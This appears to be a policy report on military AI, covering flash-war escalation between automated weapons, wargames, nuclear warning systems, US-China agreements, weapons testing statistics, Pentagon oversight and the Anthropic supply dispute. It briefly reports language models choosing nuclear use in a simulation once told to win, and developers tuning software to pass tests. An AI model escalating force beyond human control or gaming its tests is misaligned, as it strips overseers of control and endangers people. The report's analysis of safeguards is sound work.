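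## Preventing fast automated clashes from escalating

If two countries both use software that counterattacks automatically, a clash could escalate before anyone in either capital understands what is happening. Paul Scharre calls this a flash war. There is no confirmed case, so planners have to judge the danger from reasoning, a few experiments and some old false alarms.

### How a flash war would start

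The danger would start with militaries racing to react faster. If one navy lets its software return fire without human approval, a rival that waits for an officer's approval will lose more ships, so it will automate too. Scharre told Rodriguez that Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, had asked how the United States would respond if its "competitors go to Terminators, and their decisions are bad, but they're faster". The question is hard because even a military that distrusts automation might adopt it to avoid losing.

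How much speed can make up for worse decisions depends on the task. In a duel between two gunboats, software that fires in one second and is right 80 percent of the time will probably beat a crew that takes five seconds and is right 95 percent of the time. When staff choose which bridge to bomb tomorrow, saving four seconds gives no advantage. Militaries therefore face strong pressure to automate close combat, missile defence and cyber operations, but little pressure to automate most planning.

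Once both sides use automated systems, those systems react to each other. Each side has tested its own software, but it couldn't test against the enemy's because that is secret, so nobody knows how the two will behave together. If the systems respond to each other faster than officers can follow, the officers can't step in. Even an officer who manages to switch off their own side's weapons can't switch off the enemy's.

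Chen Hanghui, of the Chinese army's command college, has written that this might lead to a "singularity" on the battlefield, when combat becomes too fast for the human brain and people have to hand most decisions to machines. Two American writers, the retired general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain, call a similar idea hyperwar. Scharre writes in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, that people might still choose whether to start such a war but lose the ability to limit or end it. He thinks a battlefield singularity is unlikely in the near or even medium term. A flash war requires much less, and two automated systems in contact, both with permission to shoot back, might be enough to start one.

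### The comparison with stock markets

In May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the losses in this "flash crash" at about $1 trillion. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share if its price moves too quickly. Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent safeguard.

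The comparison is good evidence that automated systems can together produce a result none of their owners wanted. It is less helpful for predicting what happens next. A stock exchange can halt every trader at once, but no one has that power over two armies. Share prices also recovered most of their fall the same day, whereas military losses such as a sunk ship are permanent. On the other hand, trading programs act in milliseconds, while most missiles take minutes to arrive, so outside cyber operations a clash would usually leave people a little more time to respond.

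### How fast force can grow

Suppose each side answers the other's last move with 1.2 times as much force. After ten replies, the force is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times that of the first move, whether the replies take ten days or ten minutes.

Faster replies give people fewer chances to stop the escalation. At one reply a day, leaders who agree to stop after the third reply have let force grow to only 1.7 times the first move. At one reply a minute, thirty replies would pass during a half-hour phone call between them, and force would have grown to 237 times the first move if the weapons hadn't run out.

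The result depends most on the size of each reply.

| How each side replies | Force after ten replies, compared with the first move |
|---|---|
| Both at 1.2 times | 6.2 times |
| Both at the same level | No change |
| Both at 0.9 times | 0.35 times |
| One at 1.2 times, the other at 0.8 | 0.82 times |

Force can grow even if neither side is aggressive. If each side tries to match the other's attacks exactly but overestimates them by a fifth, force grows as in the first row. The last row is more hopeful, because one restrained side can stop the growth even if the other keeps escalating.

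The example also assumes that both sides have enough weapons and that their software is allowed to use them to retaliate. If the first move is five missiles, the tenth reply is 31, and the two sides will have fired about 160 in total. Most automatic weapons in service today could not take part in such an exchange. The Phalanx gun shoots at incoming missiles and has no target after they are gone. As far as is publicly known, the self-targeting drones in Ukraine don't respond to each other's attacks.

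That may be why no flash war has happened yet. Its absence so far is weak evidence about what would happen if two navies put large numbers of armed, automated boats in the same strait. The first flash war may happen in cyber operations, because defenders often have to let software respond at machine speed.

### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by the US research organisation RAND, describes a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia. China faced the United States, Japan and South Korea, and all four had many autonomous systems. China left many battlefield decisions to AI but still had crews on its ships and submarines. The United States and Japan kept people in charge of decisions and mostly risked machines rather than people.

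Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation has recounted the moves. China declared that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI system that advised it. This had little effect, because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on the system. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched.

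Next, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The US players could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine attacks and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China then launched a full missile attack on the allied fleets. The fleets withdrew after taking damage and casualties, and China declared victory. The US players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

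RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Judging by the moves, misunderstanding mattered at least as much. The US players did not know what the lone destroyer was for, and China may have thought that attacking machines carried little risk. People also seem to have had time to consider the decision to sink a crewed submarine. The game is therefore better evidence that machines send confusing signals than that a war can escalate in minutes. It was also a single game, and other players might have stopped sooner.

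RAND also found that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines take the losses, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people take the losses. A navy applying this finding would remove the crew from a patrol boat before it automated the decision to fire. But combining human decisions with uncrewed forces left the allies reacting to China, which chose when to escalate. RAND also thought that crewed forces may deter an enemy better, perhaps because attacking them means killing people.

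### Small clashes and larger wars

Governments may take more risks with drones if nobody dies when one is lost. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons makes it politically easier to start a war. They expect rivals of similar strength to fight more small conflicts, any of which could grow.

The loss of an uncrewed craft is also easier to accept. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US spy plane, killing the Chinese pilot, and China detained the American crew. In 2023 Russian pilots harassed a US drone until it crashed into the Black Sea, and the United States did not respond with force. Uncrewed craft probably make minor incidents more common and each one less dangerous. Whether the total risk rises depends on how many more incidents there are.

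Small wars could also draw in great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) treats this risk as the product of four factors: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join on opposite sides, how often that creates pressure to escalate, and how often nobody manages to calm things down. It cites a count of 61 wars involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

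By their count, no Cold War proxy conflict became a great-power war, though this excludes Korea, where US and Chinese troops fought each other. They attribute this to good management rather than low risk. Leaders could talk directly, had hours to decide, could distance themselves from their allies' actions, and knew each other's nuclear red lines. Of these conditions, AI most directly threatens the time leaders have to decide.

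A small change in the last factor can matter a great deal. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose smaller wars produce one serious crisis a year between great powers, and leaders defuse 98 percent of such crises. The chance of a great-power war is then 2 percent a year. If shorter decision times cut the leaders' success rate to 96 percent, the chance doubles to 4 percent.

Kempkey and colleagues judge whether AI is likely to raise or lower each factor, but they don't estimate the size of the change or any of these rates. Their conclusions also assume that smaller states and armed groups get capable AI. They argue persuasively that planners should look at wars such as Sudan's, which involves six outside states, as well as at Taiwan, but they give no reason to think that such wars are the larger danger.

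### Misjudging who would win

A war can also start slowly, because two governments disagree about who would win it. Scharre warned that algorithms are harder to compare than ships. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both think the odds are even, each expects to gain 40 by fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each side more than 40. But if each believes its own software gives it a 65 percent chance of winning, each expects to gain 55, and no split of 100 can give both sides that much.

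Leaders may well make this mistake, because people often overestimate what AI can do. Scharre gave Rodriguez the example of Tesla's Autopilot, which drivers trusted too much in several fatal accidents. A government that has watched its swarm win every exercise could be similarly overconfident. Exercises that let the opposing team jam, deceive and overload the swarm would give the government a more realistic idea of its chances.

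Better surveillance makes both surprise and misjudgement less likely. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States saw the preparations through satellite images and other intelligence, declassified some of what it knew, and used it to convince European allies that an attack was coming. The warning helped others prepare, but Russia invaded anyway. AI should make this kind of warning cheaper and quicker to produce.

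Surveillance that reveals tanks massing at a border tends to calm a crisis, but better surveillance of nuclear forces can make one worse. Davis points out that AI could help find mobile missiles and other weapons that a country relies on to retaliate. If a government fears that an enemy could destroy most of these in a first strike, it has a reason to launch early in a crisis.

### Petrov and the five missiles

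Warning time matters most in nuclear command, the people and systems that detect a nuclear attack and order a response. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was monitoring computers that searched satellite data for American launches (World Economic Forum, 2018). A siren sounded, and the system reported a launch, then eventually reported five missiles. Petrov correctly judged that it was a false alarm, reasoning that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five.

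Rodriguez writes that if Petrov had reported an attack, as protocol required, the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated. That is hard to know, since his superiors might also have doubted that a strike of only five missiles was real. But they would have had less time to think than he did.

Arithmetic also supported Petrov's doubts. Suppose a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, and the warning system gives a false alarm once every ten years. Over 1,000 years it gives 101 alarms, and only one of them is real. Nobody knows the true rates, and a real attack is much more likely during a crisis, but an alarm by itself is weak evidence when attacks are this rare.

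Scharre asks what an AI system would have done in Petrov's place. A current language model could certainly make Petrov's argument about the five missiles, partly because there are many accounts of him to learn from. That is little reason to trust it with the next false alarm, which may look nothing like his. A system that doubted every warning would fail in a real attack. Nuclear weapons must always work when a leader authorises their use and never work otherwise, and a change that helps meet one of these requirements often makes the other harder to meet.

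### VRYAN and the missing data

The Soviet Union also tried to predict an attack before any missile left the ground. In the 1980s it built a system called VRYAN, which collected signs that the United States might be preparing a surprise attack, such as growing stocks in blood banks and the movements of senior leaders. KGB intelligence officers had to supply the data. Their superiors judged them by how much they reported, so they sent in worthless reports.

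Modern software could catch some bad reports by comparing them with satellite images, but the officers would still have the same reason to send them. Like VRYAN, it would also lack data on what precedes a surprise nuclear attack, because there has never been one between nuclear powers. Developers can check whether software recognises a tank by looking at the tank, but a forecast is harder to check. If a system estimates a 70 percent chance of a nuclear attack and none comes, the estimate may have been wrong, or the 30 percent outcome may have happened. The system's explanation may not help either, because the explanation a model gives can differ from what produced the number.

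Simulations can't fill the gap. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found that language models avoided nuclear war in two of its games and used nuclear weapons in a third, after one side received an explicit goal of winning the dispute. Whoever designs a simulated crisis partly decides how it ends, so a warning system trained on simulations would partly learn the designer's assumptions.

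AI could still do useful work in nuclear command, such as checking whether a sensor is faulty or whether two warnings come from the same source. Software that can only question an alarm is much less likely to start a war than software that can raise one. But wrongly questioning an alarm could make a government slow to recognise a real attack, so officers would need to see the original data too.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

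In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that China had never said this before. Biden left office two months later. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) called the statement helpful and urged Trump and Xi to reaffirm it.

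They have since gone further, at least in principle. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A nuclear strike would surely count as major. But neither side has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* nine days after the meeting.

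The word "major" leaves out the clashes that could start a flash war. Two drone boats exchanging fire is not a major operation. The 2024 statement has a similar gap, because a president who orders a nuclear launch after a wrong AI warning has still kept human control in the sense of the statement. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let a machine decide on a launch anyway, and that the danger comes from arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines, which could lead people to choose war.

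Governments could close part of this gap with their own rules. According to *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025), Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said in 2025 that the Pentagon had, as far as he could tell, no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command. Such guidance could require that at least two independent kinds of sensor that don't rely on the same AI model confirm an attack before anyone advises a president to respond.

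The two governments may also find it easier to agree on this than on other issues. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that cooperation on AI in nuclear matters may now have more potential than other nuclear or AI agreements.

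### Distance and preset halts

The simplest way to stop automated forces from reacting to each other is to keep them apart. Two uncrewed boats heading towards each other at 30 knots each take about 32 minutes to close a gap of 60 kilometres, which is long enough for officers to notice and decide what to do. They close a gap of 5 kilometres in less than three minutes. Distance helps much less against missiles, and governments will resist keeping their forces out of disputed waters, where staying away can look like giving up a claim. They could still keep automated weapons out of such waters and patrol them with crewed boats.

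Scharre wants something like the market's circuit breakers for war, but he told Rodriguez that he saw no good way to call a timeout. A force can at least set limits in its own software. In the example that began with five missiles, if each side's software could fire only 40 missiles before an officer had to authorize more, one side would reach its limit at the seventh reply. Together, the two sides could fire at most 80 missiles automatically, about half as many as in ten unlimited exchanges.

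A limit on one side may be enough to end the exchange, because enemy software that is only returning fire will soon have nothing to respond to. But an enemy that planned the attack will keep firing and take advantage of the pause. The halt should therefore stop return strikes but not missile defence, so that a ship can keep shooting down incoming missiles while its officers find out what is happening. Commanders should also keep the exact limit secret so that the enemy can't plan around it.

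Testers need to check these limits by running two automated systems against each other, because a system that does not escalate against a passive target may still escalate against a copy of itself. The tests should include versions that misjudge the size of an attack.

### Hotlines

A halt gives officers time, but they also need a way to contact the other side. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed at their September 2026 summit to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) reports that a joint working group on the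 subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. In mid-November the Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that disagreements within the US administration were slowing talks on the memorandum.

Shortly before the summit, US and Chinese security experts described a possible use for the AI channel. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A call within those minutes to explain that the system was malfunctioning and its operators were shutting it down might prevent a war.

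The caller would have to know this first, and the other side would have to believe it, even though an attacker could tell the same story to gain time. A force should therefore keep records that let a duty officer see within a minute or two what its automated systems have done. Both sides should also agree in advance on evidence they could share, such as a drone's identification number and last orders. Each side also needs to answer when the other calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis. Monthly test calls about a made-up incident would be an easy way to start.

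### Rules for encounters between uncrewed craft

Hotlines are used after an incident, while rules for encounters at sea and in the air are meant to prevent one. Most of these rules assume that someone is on board. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024), some require lookouts, which an uncrewed boat can't have, and others cover only crewed craft. The article describes a wargame by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, set six years ahead in the South China Sea. In the game, a US carrier group supported the Philippines against China, and both powers operated large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and small submarines.

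The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China rejected or broke them. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, gave three reasons. The United States would probably program its craft to follow such rules anyway, public rules would pressure China, and an accident is less likely if at least one side is predictable.

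The game is not a strong test of the proposal, because the person who made the proposal also convened the game. The third reason is convincing without the game, and it fits the earlier example in which restraint by one side was enough to keep the use of force from growing. Restraint has drawbacks, as the allies found in RAND's game, but for rules about collisions they are small. An uncrewed boat that keeps 500 metres away from other vessels, broadcasts that it has no crew, and turns away when it loses its link gives up very little in a fight.

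China and the United States already have Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters. At a meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, their officers reviewed how well both sides had followed the rules and settled the agenda for the 2027 talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). Adding uncrewed craft to the rules would not require a new treaty or forum. The two sides could discuss it at the 2027 talks, or at later ones if that agenda has no room.

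## Testing, buying and overseeing military AI

A rule that an uncrewed boat must turn away when it loses its link helps only if the boat obeys it nearly every time. Someone has to test whether it does before the navy buys the boat, and again whenever the developer changes the software. In the United States, the independent office that oversees weapons tests has lost about half its civilian posts since May 2025, while the Pentagon has sped up its adoption of AI.

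### From requirement to retirement

Suppose an army wants software that finds armoured vehicles in drone video. The requirement should define the task and its limits, for example finding tanks and armoured carriers by day, in open country, from heights of 200 to 2,000 metres. It should also specify what the software does outside those limits, such as showing a warning instead of a result. Without defined limits, testers don't know which conditions to cover, and no rule forbids a commander from using the software over a town at night.

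The test pictures should resemble the likely battlefield, with mud, smoke, camouflage nets, tractors and burnt-out wrecks. The army should keep the pictures from the developer, who could otherwise tune the software to pass the test.

Soldiers then need to test the software with as little time as they would have in combat. If it marks the wrong object 2 percent of the time and operators with a minute to check catch half of the mistakes, the error rate falls to 1 percent. If operators have five seconds and catch only a tenth, it falls to 1.8 percent. Such trials can also reveal confusing controls. In the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, an officer gave an order without intending to fire, a mistake that testing the software alone would not have revealed.

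Someone whose career doesn't depend on delivering the software should decide whether to approve it, and the approval should cover only the version and uses that were tested. After that, units have to keep checking its results. Suppose a unit pauses the software if it finds four or more mistakes in 100 checked uses. It will pause needlessly about 2 percent of the time if the true error rate is still 1 percent, and it will pause about 74 percent of the time if the rate has risen to 5 percent. Soldiers should also practise working without the software, because a commander with no alternative will be reluctant to withdraw it.

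### How many trials are enough

If software fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 percent, that chance drops below 5 percent after 299 trials, so about 300 trials without a failure, as in the earlier example of a cyber agent, give 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. In general, the number of failure-free trials needed for 95 percent confidence is about three divided by the failure rate.

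Each failure during the test makes it longer.

| Failures during the test | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Trials to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |

Before they start, testers have to choose the test's length and the number of failures they will accept. A system that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing the 300-trial test by luck. If the developer can take the test five times and report only the best result, that chance rises to about 22 percent.

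The test can also reject good systems. A system that fails 0.5 percent of the time, half the permitted rate, has a 22 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A buyer who wants to avoid rejecting such a system has to pay for a longer test.

The cost of testing depends on the weapon. Firing 300 Patriot interceptors would cost about $1.2 billion, while 300 Hornet drones would cost $1.5 million. Cheap drones are much easier to test properly, and software that only marks objects in recorded video is easier still. For expensive missiles, most trials have to be simulated, and testers need enough real shots to check that the simulation is accurate.

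### Adapting enemies and frequent updates

The 300 trials support conclusions only about conditions like those tested. If 270 took place in desert and 30 in forest, all without a failure, the failure rate in forest could still be as high as 9.5 percent. If the trials used 300 pictures of the same truck, they would be closer to one trial than to 300.

An enemy will look for conditions that the testers overlooked. Suppose the software misses 1 percent of tanks. If the enemy then covers half of its tanks with a new kind of net, and the software misses 20 percent of those, it will miss 10.5 percent overall, even though the software has not changed. Testers can prepare for some of this by paying a team to fool the software before the enemy does, but that team will not think of everything.

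Updates also weaken the evidence. A new version may fix one error and introduce another, so earlier trial results still apply only if the update didn't change the relevant behaviour, which is hard to establish for a large neural network. Repeating 3,000 trials after each monthly update would mean 36,000 trials a year, or about 100 a day. That is feasible in software using recorded video, but not with soldiers on a firing range.

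A workable compromise is to run every update through the full set of recordings, repeat a smaller number of live trials, and let units keep the old version until the new one passes. The testers must also add new recordings regularly, because otherwise the developer gradually learns what is in the test and the scores overstate how much the software has improved. Urgent security fixes may not be able to wait for these tests, so the contract should let the army install them separately from changes to the model.

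### The state of US oversight

The best public evidence on how the Pentagon does this work comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Pentagon's testing policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using detailed digital models of the product, and continually asking users for feedback. The policies for buying software and urgently needed equipment included some of these practices, but the policies for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

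The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian staff and drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a larger cut of nearly 100 posts, so the two figures may cover different things.

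The number of programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, but the number per post rose from three to almost four. GAO acknowledges that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. These cuts affect all weapons, but those with AI need more testing than most because their software changes so often.

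A separate office oversees the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme, which aims to make AI safe and trustworthy enough that troops will use it. In February 2026 the office had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises GAO's October report. The council that coordinates this work across the armed forces did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI plan were still incomplete.

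The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Pentagon's technology chief said the number of staff using the chatbot service GenAI.mil rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026).

Three people could not test all of these systems, but testing is not the central office's job. It writes guidance and tools, which the services and agencies are supposed to apply, so its vacancies are weak evidence that any particular system is unsafe. GAO's survey of ten services and agencies, each of which described one use of AI, is better evidence of what happens in practice. Nine had set up oversight bodies or taken steps towards them. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said no requirements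 for their system matched the Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs. The Marine Corps reported that it could not get the Responsible AI tools on classified networks. Ten cases are too few to estimate how common these problems are among the other 368.

The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing. It denies that its reorganisation has made AI a lower priority. The Responsible AI team's parent office used to report to the deputy secretary of defence and now sits under the technology chief. Andrew Mapes, one of the office's leaders, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that this allows it to "move much more quickly". That may be true of delivering AI, but the technology chief is now responsible for both fast delivery and caution.

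### What the 2026 defence act requires

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to form a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles, and require more thorough assessments for riskier uses. It is due in June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems are due by January 2028.

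Basumallik and colleagues point out that companies release new frontier models many times a year, so the Pentagon may replace many of today's models before anyone has to assess them. It may also buy new models before assessing them. The June presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 120 days, until early October 2026, to update its purchasing rules so that it can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. That deadline fell about eight months before the framework's.

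The act defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department, and excludes systems still in research or testing. The number of users is a poor guide to danger, though the definition makes sense for office software. A tool that proposes targets to a cell of 20 people might not qualify, even though one that drafts emails for 5,000 clerks would. A planner could apply the same assessment to anything that helps choose a target, however few people use it.

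Congress also left terms such as "governance structures" undefined and set no minimum scores. Basumallik and colleagues think this is partly sensible, since thresholds written into law would soon be out of date. The Pentagon could still publish its own thresholds and explain any changes.

### Depending on a supplier

An army that builds its own software can inspect it and decide when to change it. If an army buys software from a company, its ability to do these things depends on the contract and on where the model runs. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can change it or switch it off. If it runs on the army's own network or inside a drone, the supplier usually can't, but it can stop providing updates and repairs.

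Agencies increasingly buy AI as a continuing service, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). GAO also found that the Pentagon was not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, including lessons about contract terms for testing and data rights. Each office may repeat mistakes that another has already made. In GAO's October survey, the Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

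The right to see a model's code and internal numbers would solve only part of this, because even the developers of a large model can't use them to fully predict its behavior. For most buyers, the right to unlimited testing is more valuable. The contract should also require notice before any change, access to the old version for at least as long as retesting takes, and enough documentation for someone else to take over.

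Relying on one company increases the risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with its maker, Anthropic, because any supplier can fall behind. Using several models solves that problem but requires more testing. If each model needs 3,000 trials, three models need 9,000, and staff have to learn how each one tends to fail.

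### Who may limit how the military uses a model

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's image-recognition work for Project Maven. Google let the contract run out the following year and pledged not to build AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work, and Google dropped the pledge in 2025. That July, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the Pentagon, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

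Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth directed that AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused to accept this term on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove Claude.

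The Pentagon argues that defence software must be available for all lawful purposes, and there is a good practical reason for this. If eight suppliers each set their own limits, a commander would have to remember eight sets of rules and might have to argue with a company's lawyers during an operation. Another reason is that voters can remove a government but not a company's managers.

The argument for supplier limits is that developers know where their models are unreliable and shouldn't have to sell them for a use they consider unsafe. Requiring only that a use be "lawful" is also a weak limit where the law permits a lot. Directive 3000.09, for instance, doesn't require a person to approve each attack. But a developer may know little about the battlefield and can set limits that are too strict or too loose.

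The courts have considered the narrower question of what the government may do to a supplier that refuses. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but not to order contractors to cut unrelated business with Anthropic. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk.

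Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, also objects that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors. The court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would.

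The removal of Claude also tested, on a large scale, what happens when the military loses a supplier. The 180 days ended on 2 September. Eight days later Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the work on Maven had moved months earlier. He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Michael had an interest in describing the change as a success, and user satisfaction doesn't measure accuracy. Nobody has published a comparison of the three models' error rates in targeting work. Still, the move shows that the military can replace a language model within months. Replacing the vision software in thousands of drones could take longer, because the drones need to be updated and retested.

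OpenAI and xAI have benefited from the dispute, as Maven's other contractors did when Google left. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put more tools on classified networks for "lawful operational use". When the buyer can switch suppliers, one company's refusal may delay a use but will rarely prevent it. A limit set by law would bind every supplier and the Pentagon itself. Supporters of Anthropic's two limits therefore have more to gain from legislation than from the next contract, and opponents can also make their case to Congress.

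### Whether to certify before buying

The Pentagon's January strategy says that "speed wins", and delaying a new system that works leads to more deaths. Suppose an automatic drone interceptor would save one soldier a week. Waiting for 13 weeks of testing would mean 13 more deaths. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance of a hidden fault that would bring down a friendly helicopter with 12 people on board. The expected loss from skipping the tests would be 0.6 lives. The army should field the interceptor at once and keep testing.

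Software that proposes buildings to bomb needs more testing. If it makes one more error per 100 strikes than the staff it replaces, a force that makes 100 strikes a day will hit, on average, one more wrong building every day. A military that counts only its own losses will test too little, because the people harmed are inside those buildings and have no say in the purchase. Waiting also usually does less harm here, since the staff can already find targets.

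Both calculations rely on an estimate of how likely a fault is, which a buyer can't make without some testing. The first trials are the most informative. Thirty trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 10 percent, and it takes another 270 to show that it is below 1 percent. An army can therefore learn a lot in the first few days, give the system to a few units for the uses that went well, and continue the trials while they use it.

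Weapons programmes often blame delays on problems that tests uncovered, even when the delays started elsewhere. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019. GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because it exposes plans that were often unrealistic from the start. If the test were cancelled, the fault would remain and soldiers would discover it instead. Involving testers when the army writes the requirement would save time, since a design is cheaper to change than a finished weapon.

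Requiring full certification before any purchase works poorly for software that changes every month, but buying first and testing later is worse for systems that choose targets. A sensible rule would allow early use when mistakes are easy to notice and reverse, and require full trials before a system can attack people or buildings. Emergency approvals should expire after perhaps 90 days unless testers have finished the remaining trials. Otherwise, a commander who has come to rely on the system will always have a reason to postpone the trials.

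## Agreeing limits between states

An army that spends three months testing a weapon may face an enemy that skipped the tests, and that risk creates pressure to test less. Governments could ease that pressure by accepting the same limits. They have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013. In November 2026 they again failed to start negotiating a treaty, but they agreed to draft some kind of text by 2028.

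### What states could limit

In August the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose operators can't predict what they will do (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants the ban on targeting people to cover weapons that target people in practice, as well as those designed to (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026).

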